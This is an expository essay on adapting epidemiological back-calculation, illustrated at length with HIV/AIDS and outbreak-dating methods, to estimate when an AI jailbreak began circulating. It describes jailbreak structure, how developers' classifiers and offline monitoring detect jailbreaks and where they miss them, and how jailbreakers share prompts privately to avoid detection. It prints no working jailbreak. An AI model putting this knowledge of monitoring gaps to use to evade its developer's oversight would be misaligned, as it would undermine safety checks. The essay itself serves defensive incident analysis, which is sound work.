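# Estimating when a jailbreak began to spread by epidemiological back-calculation

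## The dating problem and the records a developer has

Back-calculation is a family of statistical methods that use the dates of diagnosis to estimate when people caught a disease. It works because the time between infection and diagnosis varies from person to person in a pattern that epidemiologists can measure separately. The developer of an AI model faces a similar question when it discovers a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The developer knows when it noticed the jailbreak and wants to know when the jailbreak began to spread.

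In an invented example, a developer first detects a jailbreak on 1 June. Over the next two weeks its staff detect 40 more uses, where a use is one request in which somebody tries the jailbreak on the developer's model. By 15 June they have a list of 41 detection dates, which very different histories could have produced. Somebody may have devised the jailbreak on 29 May and posted it that evening, and the developer caught it almost at once. Or a few dozen people may have used it since February, and only the developer's monitoring changed on 1 June.

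### What makes 41 uses one jailbreak

To count 41 uses of one jailbreak, the developer needs a way to tell that they belong together. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a study of how the performance of jailbreak detectors changes over time, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split a malicious prompt into an *exploit*, the wording that gets past the safeguards, and a *payload*, the harmful instruction or question that the user wants answered. The exploit is the reusable part, and the developer wants to date its start. If one person attaches a question about malware to an exploit and another attaches a question about explosives, both have used the same jailbreak.

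Jailbreaks differ in how many requests they work for. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests, and nonuniversal if it works for only one or a few. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The difference matters for dating because people pass on what others can use, so a narrow jailbreak may have a first use but never spread. Piet and colleagues point out that a single-purpose jailbreak is of no help to anyone with a different purpose, and they believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild so far are universal.

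### How detection happens and what date it leaves

Detection here means that the developer recognises that someone has used the jailbreak, or that an account is using it. This can happen in several ways, which do not all give the same kind of date.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that accompany the main model and block dangerous or possibly dangerous uses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with a set of them for cybersecurity. Classifiers act at the time of the request, so the date they detect a use is also the date it occurred. But a block alone doesn't identify a jailbreak attempt, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers with a "safety margin" that also stops some harmless requests. A raw list of blocks therefore mixes jailbreak attempts with ordinary work. Uses that the classifiers miss look like any other request in the logs.

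Offline monitoring means reviewing conversations after they have happened. Anthropic names it as one of its further safety layers, and the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, mentions monitoring end users alongside classifiers. Piet and colleagues tried one such method, a program that separates the exploit from the payload, attaches the exploit to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model now answers them. At a 1% false alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than their trained detector did, but it caught some novel attacks that the trained detector had missed. Offline monitoring is especially useful for dating because it leaves both the timestamp of the request and the date a person or program flagged it. The gap between the two is the detection delay.

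When an outsider reports a jailbreak, the developer has a record of the date it was told. Anthropic takes submissions from security researchers through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and other developers pay bug bounties or invite testers in. Such a report may be unrelated to any misuse. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which CNAS says took six hours of testing. The date of such a finding shows when a skilled team looked, but not whether other people already had the same technique.

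Public posts also help with dating. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after the release of Fable 5, a person known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed its safety layer. If such a claim is true, the jailbreak was invented no later than the date of the post, and it may be much older. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, found that prompts reached websites on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, and that some users ask others to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. More recent research by the threat intelligence firm Open Measures, summarised in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, describes people developing jailbreaks together on Discord and selling them on Telegram. A developer who watches only X will therefore find some jailbreaks late and miss others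 entirely.

### Four dates that "when did it begin?" could mean

The question in the invented case is ambiguous. In one history that fits the case, somebody works out the exploit on 3 March while experimenting with another company's model. On 10 March she tries it on the developer's model. She keeps it to herself until 20 April, when she shares it in a chat group and strangers begin to use it. The developer detects it on 1 June.

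A jailbreak's history includes four dates: its *invention*; its *first use* by anyone; the *start of circulation*, when several unconnected people begin using it; and its *first detection*. If a jailbreak is detected 90 days after its invention and 42 days after it starts circulating, someone who reports the invention date to a colleague who wanted the start of circulation is wrong by 48 days, even if the calculation is correct.

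This order does not always hold. A developer may detect a jailbreak while its inventor is still the only user, and it may then never start to circulate. An inventor who experiments directly on the developer's model will usually first use the jailbreak on the day of invention, because trying an exploit is how one learns that it works. Piet and colleagues also separate discovery from adoption in their account of how jailbreaks spread. Users discover an exploit and share it on social platforms, and adoption at scale follows over time.

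### The epidemiological vocabulary

Hardly anyone observes an infection, the event in which a pathogen establishes itself in a person. The health authority learns of the case only when something visible follows, such as symptoms, a positive test or a death. For a jailbreak, the counterpart of an infection is a use, or an account's first use, and the counterpart of a diagnosis is a detection.

The incubation period is the time from infection to symptoms. It differs between people, so epidemiologists describe it with a distribution, which gives the share of people who fall ill after one day, two days, and so on. For COVID-19, *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) uses a distribution with a median of 5.1 days, whose parameters put about 95% of people between roughly 2 and 11 days. The study adds a second delay, from symptoms to the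 official report, which depends on the institutions that count cases and so varies by place and time. For Qatar the median is 3 days. In Hong Kong it ranged from 3 to 9 days over the phases of the epidemic.

Incidence is the number of new infections in a given period, such as a day or a week. The number of people infected at one moment is a different measure, because it includes those who caught the disease earlier and still have it. Epidemiologists want incidence by date of infection, but they get counts by date of diagnosis. Every rise and fall appears later in these counts because diagnosis follows infection, and looks flatter because people infected on the same day are diagnosed on different days.

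Back-calculation is meant to reverse that blurring. If every patient fell ill exactly five days after infection, shifting the curve of cases five days earlier would give the curve of infections. Because the delay varies, epidemiologists instead look for a history of infections that, after random delays, would produce roughly the diagnoses doctors recorded. They have to get the distribution of delays from other data, usually from patients whose date of exposure is known. Egan and Hall, in *A review of back-calculation techniques and their potential to inform mitigation strategies*, define the method broadly as inferring the normally unobservable features of whatever led to an outbreak, including the time of exposure and the source. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, use a closely related method to estimate a single date, that of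 an epidemic's first infection, from its first reported cases.

### Why a developer would want the date

The start date helps to bound how much misuse went unseen. Suppose, in the invented case, that strangers used the jailbreak ten times a day before anybody noticed. The developer would have 30 conversations to review for harm if this went on for three days, and 420 if it went on for 42. The date also affects the estimate of how many people have the technique. They still have it after the developer blocks it, and can reword it or try it on another company's model.

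When an outbreak is detected, epidemiologists likewise ask how many people are already infected. *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026), a modelling study, gives a worked example in which 39 people are infected at the average time of detection, 28 of them in the exposed stage. The study uses these figures as the starting point for modelling what happens once the authorities intervene. The figures depend on the disease and surveillance assumed. Because the moment of detection is partly a matter of chance, the study treats the number infected by then as a probability distribution.

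The scales that developers and policy analysts have proposed for rating jailbreaks do not measure how long a jailbreak has been in use. CNAS proposed one in June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline over a reported jailbreak (from 12 June to 1 July, by the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). It covers universality, depth (whether the jailbreak survives long conversations and agentic work), unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it). Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from July 2026, adds up scores for capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth (the number of distinct offensive tasks it works on), ease of weaponization (the effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack) and discoverability (how easily an attacker can obtain it). The Frontier Model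 Forum released version 1.0 of its rating framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* lists its components as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The framework is open for comment until 21 December 2026, according to Kumari, in *Explained*.

These scales reasonably omit the start date because they rate a technique, and its age doesn't make it more powerful. But the date is evidence for some of the scores. Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If strangers were using the same exploit six weeks before the report, that zero is wrong, and a developer would only find out by trying to date the jailbreak.

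### Looking the date up, or estimating it

Often no estimate is necessary, because a developer with complete logs can search every stored request for the exploit's wording and sort the matches by time. The earliest match gives the time of first use on that developer's model, to the second. The same search shows how long each use went undetected. Statistical inference from detection dates would be a poor substitute, so a developer should search first.

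However, logs expire. Anthropic introduced a requirement to retain customer data for 30 days with Fable so that it could research and mitigate jailbreaks, although this somewhat hurt its relations with customers. Suppose the developer in the invented case keeps its logs for only 30 days. A search on 1 June reaches back to 2 May. If the earliest match is on 24 May, with none in the previous three weeks, then 24 May is very probably the date of first use. If there are matches back to 2 May, the jailbreak began earlier and the developer has to estimate when. Waiting makes this worse, because a search on 15 June reaches back only to 16 May.

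A second gap is other providers' traffic. An exploit may have circulated for weeks on a rival's model before anyone tried it on the developer's own, and no developer can search a competitor's logs. Outside researchers have no better access. Piet and colleagues wanted to test their detectors on user traffic from model providers but gave up the idea because of privacy restrictions.

The third gap is variants that nobody has recognised. A search for known wording misses earlier versions that were phrased differently. Detectors help, but they miss some jailbreaks too. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and left it unchanged, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. That is still a small share, but their data consist of known, human-written, general-purpose jailbreaks, and they assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade the detector.

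A web search and two preprint searches on 4 December 2026 found no published work that applies back-calculation to jailbreaks. These brief searches may have missed some, and a developer might well do such work internally without disclosing it. The closest work was *Artificial Intelligence Based Malware Analysis* (2017), which describes a program that estimates a probability distribution for each malicious file's creation date, partly from when the file was first seen. On synthetic data, its estimates were more accurate when files were less obfuscated, and its expected error was about the same under two different patterns of delay between creation and first sighting, neither of which the program had in advance. But the program dates a file's creation, which corresponds to a jailbreak's invention rather than the start of its spread.

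## How back-calculation reconstructed HIV infections

Back-calculation has no published application to jailbreaks, so the best evidence of what it can do comes from the HIV epidemic, for which statisticians devised it. In the 1980s health authorities counted people with AIDS, the late stage of HIV infection, but had no count of infections. Doctors identified the first AIDS cases in 1981, and scientists recognised the virus only in 1984, according to the *Report of the Workgroup on Epidemiology and Surveillance*, so for three years nobody could test for it. Even once a test existed, most infected people had no reason to take one, because they had no symptoms. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, put the median symptom-free stage at 8 to 11 years without treatment, and people can pass the virus on during it.

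By 20 October 1986, the United States had recorded 26,566 AIDS cases (Wells, 1986). A workshop held by the CDC, the federal public health agency, later estimated that about 750,000 Americans had HIV at the start of that year, or about 28 for every AIDS case recorded by that October. National forecasts of the epidemic varied so widely that in September 1987 the chairmen of three House subcommittees asked the GAO, the audit office of Congress, to review them.

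### The convolution equation

Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail published a way around the missing infections in the *Lancet* in December 1986, and a fuller account in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1988. One equation connects the AIDS diagnoses to the unknown infections and the distribution of the incubation period:

y(t) = Σ x(s) · f(t − s), summed over all periods s up to t

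Here x(s) is the number of people infected in period s, f(t − s) is the probability that an infected person is diagnosed exactly t − s periods later, and y(t) is the expected number of diagnoses in period t. People infected in the same period are diagnosed at different times, so the diagnoses in any one period are summed over all the earlier periods of infection. This sum is called a convolution. *Evidence synthesis for stochastic epidemic models* (Birrell, De Angelis and Presanis, 2017) uses an integral instead of the sum, but its version is otherwise the same.

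To illustrate the equation, suppose 10 people catch a disease in period 1, 20 in period 2, 40 in period 3 and nobody after that. Doctors diagnose 20% of each group in the period of infection, 50% one period later and 30% two periods later.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses among the 10 infected in period 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | | |
| Diagnoses among the 20 infected in period 2 | | 4 | 10 | 6 | |
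| Diagnoses among the 40 infected in period 3 | | | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| All diagnoses | 2 | 9 | 21 | 26 | 12 |

The health authority sees only the bottom row. Diagnoses peak in period 4, when infections have already stopped.

The equation gives expected numbers, and real counts scatter around them. Analysts often assume the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events. If the expected count is 21, the real count typically differs from it by four or five. The simple form of the equation also uses the same delay distribution, f, for everybody, whenever they were infected. As Sun and colleagues point out, the equation is easy to rewrite so that f depends on the date of infection. It is harder to find out how f changed over time.

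### Why the first estimate was a minimum

Brookmeyer and Gail called their *Lancet* paper "Minimum size of the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome (AIDS) epidemic in the United States". The estimate is a minimum because it leaves out future infections, as the invented example shows. By the end of period 3, an analyst has seen 32 diagnoses (2, 9 and 21). If she has good reason to think that infections doubled each period, she can calculate that a person infected by then has a 32 in 70 chance of having been diagnosed. Dividing the 32 diagnoses by that chance gives 70 infections. The other 38 people will be diagnosed in periods 4 and 5, even if nobody else is ever infected.

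Brookmeyer and Gail's likelihood, the formula that measures how well a candidate history accounts for the counts, has the same structure. As Sun and colleagues describe it, everyone infected before a cut-off date either was diagnosed in one of several intervals or has not yet been diagnosed, and the analyst estimates how many are undiagnosed. The likelihood excludes people infected after the cut-off date.

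In a 1989 paper in *Statistics in Medicine*, Brookmeyer and Damiano projected 287,100 American AIDS cases by the end of 1992 if nobody caught HIV after 1 July 1987, and 330,600 if people kept catching it at a constant rate. Five and a half years of new infections raised the projection by only 15%. Neither figure allowed for AIDS cases that doctors never reported, which is another reason to treat both as low.

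The small difference helped forecasters, because most of the people who would develop AIDS in the next few years already had the virus. According to the National Academies' *Confronting AIDS* (1988), the method's short-term projections were close to the CDC's own. But if five years of infections hardly change the number of diagnoses, that number is poor evidence about infections in those years.

### Running the sum backwards

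An analyst can recover the infections in the example by working through the counts in order. The 2 people diagnosed in period 1 must also have been infected then. Doctors diagnose 20% of people in the period they are infected, so 2 / 0.2 = 10 people were infected in period 1. Those 10 account for 5 of the 9 diagnoses in period 2. The other 4 come from new infections, so 4 / 0.2 = 20 people were infected in period 2. In period 3, the first two groups account for 3 and 10 of the 21 diagnoses. That leaves 8, so 8 / 0.2 = 40 people were infected in period 3. The same steps give zero infections for periods 4 and 5, which matches the true history exactly.

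Now suppose one more person happens to get an early diagnosis, so that the first count is 3 instead of 2 and nothing else changes.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from 2, 9, 21, 26, 12 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered from 3, 9, 21, 26, 12 | 15 | 7.5 | 63.75 | −40.6 | 65.9 |

One extra diagnosis has produced an impossible history, with minus 41 infections in period 4. The arithmetic is still correct, because putting this history into the convolution equation gives exactly the diagnosis counts 3, 9, 21, 26 and 12.

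Dividing by 0.2 magnifies the error. The extra diagnosis adds 5 infections to the estimate for period 1. Those 5 infections would have led to 2.5 diagnoses in period 2, so the calculation attributes 2.5 fewer diagnoses to people infected in period 2. Dividing by 0.2 again lowers the estimate for that period by 12.5 infections. The calculation then compensates by overestimating infections in period 3. With these delay probabilities, the errors alternate in sign, and in the long run each is about 1.5 times as large as the one before.

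Direct inversion is unreliable when few diagnoses come promptly and most come later. AIDS is close to the worst case, since hardly anyone develops it in the first year after infection. If doctors instead diagnosed 60% of people in the period they were infected, 30% one period later and 10% two periods later, one extra diagnosis in period 1 would change the first three estimates by about +1.7, −0.8 and +0.1, and the effect would then die away.

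Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when tiny changes in the data can produce huge changes in the answer. A standard example is deconvolution, or undoing a convolution, which engineers use to sharpen blurred images and signals. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani, 2021), which applies deconvolution to daily case reports, describes regularisation as the traditional remedy. The analyst looks for a plausible history of infections that fits the counts reasonably well rather than exactly. HIV statisticians tried several definitions of "plausible".

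### Choosing a plausible history

The most drastic choice is a curve with only a few adjustable numbers. If an analyst assumes that infections in the example doubled each period, the only unknown is the number infected in period 1. Seven times that number must match the 71 recorded diagnoses (including the extra one), so the best estimate is 71 / 7, which gives 10.1, 20.3 and 40.6 infections in the three periods. The extra diagnosis now barely changes the estimates. The drawback is that the analyst assumed the doubling, so she would have reported a steady rise even if infections had really jumped from nothing to 35 a period.

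A less rigid infection curve can be built from simple pieces. In their early work, Brookmeyer and Gail used step functions, in which the infection rate stays constant for some years and then changes. Rosenberg and co-workers generalised this by writing the infection curve as a weighted sum of chosen functions, so that only the weights had to be estimated from the data. Sun and colleagues note that if the steps are too short, the estimate again follows every fluctuation in the counts. Joel Hay, one of the analysts at the CDC workshop, fitted yearly infections by least squares and simply ruled out negative numbers, according to an appendix to the CDC report.

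Another method, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, lets the number of infections in each period vary freely and improves a guess step by step. Becker, Watson and Carlin applied it to AIDS in 1991. In the example with the faulty first count, an analyst might start by guessing 20 infections in each of the three periods. The convolution equation then predicts 4, 14, 20, 16 and 6 diagnoses, while the recorded counts are 3, 9, 21, 26 and 12.

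The algorithm next shares out the recorded diagnoses among the periods that could have produced them. Under the guess, 10 of the 14 diagnoses predicted for period 2 belong to people infected in period 1, so period 1 receives 10/14 of the 9 real ones, which is 6.4. It also receives all 3 diagnoses from period 1 and 6.3 of the 21 from period 3, for a total of 15.7. The same sharing gives 22.8 for period 2 and 32.5 for period 3. These three numbers become the new guess, and the analyst repeats the procedure until they stop moving, at about 12.9, 16.6 and 41.5. In symbols, each round computes

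new x(s) = x(s) · Σ f(t − s) · y(t) / μ(t), summed over t

where μ(t) is the number of diagnoses predicted by the current guess. If some people infected in period s could still be waiting for a diagnosis, the analyst also divides by the probability that a diagnosis would have come by now. Since every term is positive, no estimate can go below zero.

The result is much closer to the truth than 15, 7.5 and 63.75, but the example is easier than a real problem. It assumes that infections occurred in only three periods, so the algorithm had five counts from which to estimate three unknowns. With one unknown for every period and long delays, an EM estimate will still become jagged if the algorithm runs for many rounds, because it starts to fit the noise. Becker, Watson and Carlin therefore added a smoothing step to each round, which replaces each period's number with a weighted average of itself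 and its neighbours. With weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, the 22.8 above would become 23.5. Becker and Marschner (1993), in *A Method for Estimating the Age-Specific Relative Risk of HIV-Infection*, used the smoothed algorithm on Australian data, and justified the smooth curve by strong prior expectations about how an epidemic behaves.

That expectation is reasonable in the middle of an epidemic but less so at the very beginning. If the true history is 0, 0, 40, 40, the same weights turn the second number into 10, which places infections in a period that had none. The next round of EM will remove some of them, but smoothing still tends to blur the date the epidemic started.

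Outside epidemiology, the unsmoothed update is called Richardson-Lucy deconvolution, after two scientists who devised it in the 1970s to restore images blurred by optics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Updating Scheme for Pandemics*, used it to estimate daily COVID-19 infections. They started from the curve of confirmed cases, shifted back by the most common delay, and applied the update repeatedly. They stopped as soon as the predicted cases differed from the recorded ones by no more than chance would explain. Stopping early replaced smoothing as the form of regularisation, because the first rounds recover the broad shape of the curve and the later ones mostly fit noise.

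Splines are a compromise between the rigid curve and the free one. A spline joins short polynomial pieces smoothly at points called knots. With few knots it is almost as stiff as a parametric curve, and with too many it overfits. Other analysts keep many free values but subtract a penalty for roughness when they score a candidate history, so a sharp bend improves the score only if it fits the counts much better. New methods still use roughness penalties. Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, uses deconvolution with a smoothness penalty to estimate how fast an infection is spreading, and adds a further constraint on the most recent estimates.

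### Weak evidence at both ends of the curve

Diagnosis counts alone give poor estimates of recent infections because most recently infected people have yet to be diagnosed. In the example, 40 infections in period 3 lead to an expected 21 diagnoses in that period, of which only 8 come from the new infections. If 60 people had been infected instead, the expected count would be 25. Counts of this size typically vary by four or five by chance, so an analyst at the end of period 3 can't tell whether 40 or 60 people were infected. In period 4, the expected counts are 26 and 36, which are easier to tell apart.

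AIDS takes years to develop after HIV infection. Commenting on Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell's review of back-calculation, the statisticians John Carlin and Andrew Gelman observed that infection rates could therefore jump substantially in the last year or two with little effect on diagnoses. They were puzzled that the review's error margins for those years were so narrow, and suspected that smoothing was determining the estimates where the data were uninformative.

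Another discussant of the review showed that estimates for recent years depend mostly on the analyst's choice of roughness penalty. A penalty on changes in the growth rate continues the earlier trend as an exponential, a penalty on changes in slope continues it as a straight line, and a step function holds it flat. The discussant thought that measurements of recent infection would help more than better smoothing.

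Some analysts wait for later diagnoses before reporting estimates for a given year. In *Using a HIV registry to develop accurate estimates for the HIV care cascade*, researchers in Singapore used diagnoses up to the end of 2016 but reported estimates only for 2014, because they expected wide error margins for the later years. The wait is shorter for a disease with short delays. Jahja and colleagues used COVID-19 reports with a median delay of 8 days. They found that estimates for the most recent period were volatile, and used medical claims, surveys and search data to stabilize them.

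Estimates of infections in the early years depend on knowing the incubation period, even though almost everyone infected then has had time to fall ill. In *Uncertainty of AIDS Incubation Time and Its Effects on Back-Calculation Estimates*, Gigli and Verdecchia (2000) tested how uncertainty about this period affects the results. They took their incubation distribution from a study of 898 Italians who had acquired HIV between 1982 and 1990. They then drew 200 alternative versions of it, all consistent with the study's precision, and ran the back-calculation on Italian AIDS counts with each one. The median incubation periods in these versions ranged from 1 year to more than 24, though most were close to the original estimate.

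For all Italian men, the standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) changed as follows.

| Year of infection | Estimated infections | Standard error, incubation treated as known | Standard error, incubation uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1,617 | 83 | 331 |
| 1984 | 4,950 | 105 | 720 |
| 1986 | 10,418 | 181 | 1,081 |
| 1989 | 4,840 | 196 | 449 |
| 1992 | 5,012 | 342 | 465 |

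Treating the incubation period as known makes the estimate for 1984 appear to be one of the most precise, with an error of 2%. Accounting for uncertainty in the incubation period raises that error to 15%. The error for 1992 rises only from 7% to 9%, because it was already large. In small groups, such as men infected through heterosexual sex, the increase is modest for every year because the small number of cases is the main source of error.

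The long delays between infection and AIDS explain this. A man infected in 1984 could appear in the AIDS register at any time up to 1994, when the counts ended, so an estimate for 1984 relies on the chance of falling ill after eight, nine or ten years. Those chances form the right-hand tail of the incubation distribution, which a study running from 1982 to 1990 had barely begun to observe. Gigli and Verdecchia note that small changes in the incubation estimate change this tail a great deal. This is awkward for dating the start of anything, because the start lies at the early end of the curve.

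### One set of diagnoses, several epidemics

Gigli and Verdecchia varied a single incubation estimate. A more serious problem is that different groups of patients give different estimates. In *The Impact of Uncertainty in the AIDS Incubation Period on Reconstructions*, Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1991) estimated the distribution separately from three cohorts (groups of people whom researchers had followed over time), and the results differed substantially. They then ran a back-calculation with each estimate. All the resulting histories fitted the reported AIDS counts equally well, but they implied quite different total numbers of infections.

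A good fit to the diagnosis counts is no evidence that the delay distribution is right. In the invented example, the first three counts are 2, 9 and 21, and delay probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 lead back to 10, 20 and 40 infections. If half of all infected people instead wait longer than anyone has yet observed, so that the first three probabilities are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.15, then 20, 40 and 80 infections produce exactly the same counts. The epidemic is then twice as large, and no analysis of the diagnoses so far can reveal it.

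In a companion paper, *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation* (1992), the same three statisticians tried to estimate from the data how the incubation period had changed over time, for instance through treatment. These estimates too depended heavily on the distribution they started from. They concluded that it was difficult to put meaningful error bounds on back-calculated infections, and that the method may be too unreliable to use without other information on how many people have HIV and how many are catching it. The earlier paper raises this concern specifically for populations without precise information on incubation times, such as drug users who inject, heterosexuals, and women.

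Taylor (1989), in *Models for the HIV infection and AIDS epidemic in the United States*, varied the infection curve and the incubation distribution. His best model still gave a range of 563,000 to 1,110,000 Americans infected in April 1987. Diagnosis counts also had to be adjusted for late reports, which added to the variation between estimates. Hay's adjusted AIDS counts were lower than the CDC's, and using the CDC's counts instead raised his estimate of total infections by 14% to 25%.

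Carlin and Gelman accepted that the results were highly sensitive to the incubation distribution. But they thought Bacchetti and colleagues, who had presented several distributions side by side, seemed "strangely reluctant" to judge between them, when some were surely more suitable than others for a given group of patients. Bacchetti and colleagues also described attempts to model the effect of treatment as contrary to the original spirit of back-calculation. Carlin and Gelman found this peculiar, since the method had avoided such modelling only by making strong, unverifiable assumptions.

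Their alternative was a Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst gives each candidate incubation distribution a prior probability based on everything known about it, then updates these probabilities using the AIDS counts. The final range for past infections then includes the uncertainty about which distribution is right. They warned that the counts might change the probabilities very little, and the doubled epidemic above shows why. If two distributions fit the counts equally well, their relative probabilities stay as the analyst first set them. A Bayesian analysis makes that judgement explicit and includes it in the error margins, but it can't replace the missing measurement. Their own program, still at an early stage, treated the incubation distribution as known and had difficulty producing the full range of plausible infection histories.

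I think Bacchetti and colleagues are right on the central point of this dispute. Judgement can rule out an implausible incubation distribution, but three careful cohort studies had produced three different estimates, and choosing between them for a group nobody had studied would be guesswork. Carlin and Gelman are right about how to report the resulting uncertainty.

### A clock inside each diagnosis

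Better data improved the method more than better statistics did. Once a blood test for HIV existed, many people learned of their infection years before they had symptoms, and analysts could use these diagnoses alongside AIDS counts. *Age-specific back-projection of HIV diagnosis data* (Becker, Lewis and colleagues, 2003) combined the two and estimated quantities that earlier analysts had taken as known. HIV diagnoses come sooner after infection than AIDS does, so they reveal more about infections in recent years. But they add another unknown delay, the time from infection to a positive test, which depends on when people choose to be tested.

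A CD4 count taken at diagnosis helps estimate that delay. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so the count falls as the infection advances and gives a rough idea of how long ago the person caught the virus. In one model that Sun and colleagues describe, the square root of the count falls at a constant rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man's count starts at 625, with a square root of 25, and the root drops by 1.5 a year. If his first test shows 361 cells, with a root of 19, he has had the virus for about four years. People start at different levels and their counts fall at different rates, so the estimate for any one person is imprecise, but thousands of estimates together give much more information than diagnosis dates alone.

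Multi-state models use the same information for a whole population. They divide untreated infection into stages by CD4 count, with AIDS as the last. In each period, an infected person may be diagnosed, move to the next stage or remain in the current one. Many diagnoses at high counts suggest recent infection and frequent testing, while many at low counts suggest old infections that went unnoticed. The analyst can therefore estimate both the number of infections and the delay to diagnosis from the same data, whereas Brookmeyer and Gail had to take the delay from other sources.

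*Estimating HIV Incidence, Time to Diagnosis, and the Undiagnosed HIV Epidemic* (2015) applied such a model, with splines for the infection curve, to men who have sex with men in the Netherlands. It estimated that 15,400 of these men were infected between 1980 and 2011 (95% confidence interval 15,000 to 16,000). Infections peaked around 1985 and again around 2005. The mean time from infection to diagnosis fell from 6.1 years between 1984 and 1995 to 2.6 years by 2011. At the end of 2011, an estimated 1,750 men had undiagnosed HIV, and 16% of them had been infected for more than five years.

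The researchers tested the model on simulated data, for which they knew the true number of infections, and most of the true values fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. This is a good test of whether the calculation can recover past infections from diagnoses and CD4 counts. Early methods based only on AIDS diagnoses often could not recover them for recent years. It is a weaker test of the Dutch estimates, because a simulation can't show how fast CD4 counts fall in Dutch patients. Sun and colleagues warn that models of this kind still depend heavily on the assumed speed of progression between stages. But doctors can measure that speed in patients over a few years, so it is easier to check than the old incubation distribution, which required waiting a decade for patients to develop AIDS.

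## Dating the first case of an outbreak

The date of the first infection is harder to estimate than the HIV statisticians' yearly totals, because so few cases come from the start of an epidemic. Suppose an epidemic begins with one person, and the number of new infections doubles every five days. After 50 days, 1,023 people have caught the disease, but only 31 of them caught it in the first 25 days. If doctors detect one infection in ten, they have about 100 cases on record. Perhaps three of those come from the first 25 days, and there is a 90% chance that the first person isn't among them.

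Curve methods also do not model how an epidemic starts. *Back-projection improves inference from sparsely sampled genomic surveillance data* applies deconvolution to viral variants. It treats infections as random events whose rate changes over time, and does not model people catching the virus from each other. This makes the curve flexible enough to follow almost any epidemic, but going back in time, it can drop from 0.4 infections in one week to 0.1 in the week before and fade away without ever reaching a first case.

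To date the first case, an analyst needs some idea of how the early patients were infected. They may all have caught the disease from one source at one time, much as a jailbreak can reach all its users through one popular post. Or each may have caught it from an earlier patient, much as users can pass a jailbreak along privately.

### When everyone is exposed at once

If the food at a dinner is contaminated, the guests who fall ill were all infected on the same evening. Epidemiologists call this a common-source or point-source outbreak. With only one date of infection, the curve of onset dates has the same shape as the distribution of incubation periods, and the analyst only has to find where it begins. Egan and Hall reviewed back-calculation for acute diseases that do not spread between people. They used it to improve estimates of how long people would need to take antibiotics in an outbreak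 of inhaled anthrax.

Philip Sartwell, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, did the classic work on such outbreaks. He found that the incubation periods of acute infections tend to follow a lognormal distribution, as Nishiura (2007) recounts in *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases*. The logarithms of these periods follow the normal bell curve, so most people fall ill fairly close to the median and a few fall ill much later. Sartwell summarised each disease by its median and a "dispersion factor". About two thirds of people fall ill between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it.

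An invented disease has a median incubation period of 12 days and a dispersion factor of 1.5, so about 16% of people fall ill within 8 days of exposure, half within 12 and 84% within 18. Investigators of an outbreak find that half of the patients had fallen ill by 20 June. Counting back 12 days gives 8 June as the estimated date of exposure. With 40 patients, chance would typically shift this estimate by only about a day.

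The date can even be estimated without knowing the median. Takeshi Hirayama, a Japanese epidemiologist who took up Sartwell's idea, used the fact that a lognormal distribution is symmetrical in ratios. Let x be the unknown time from exposure to the median onset. If 16% of patients fell ill by a date a days before the median, and 84% by a date b days after it, then

x / (x − a) = (x + b) / x, which gives x = ab / (b − a)

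In the example, 16% of patients had fallen ill by 16 June and 84% by 26 June, so a is 4, b is 6, and x is 24 / 2, or 12 days, which again gives 8 June. If the 84% point had come one day earlier, b would be 5 and x would be 20, moving the estimated exposure back to 31 May. If it had come one day later, x would be 9.3 days and the estimate would be around 10 or 11 June. The formula magnifies small errors because it divides by the small difference between b and a. An analyst who knows the incubation distribution in advance avoids this problem.

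Nishiura notes that Sartwell's and Hirayama's estimates also depend heavily on which percentiles the analyst picks. Statisticians later turned to maximum likelihood, which uses every onset date and estimates the exposure date along with the median and the spread. The calculation often fails to converge. To get around this, Toshiro Tango fixed a candidate exposure date, calculated the best median and spread for it, and repeated this for other dates until he found the one that made the data most probable.

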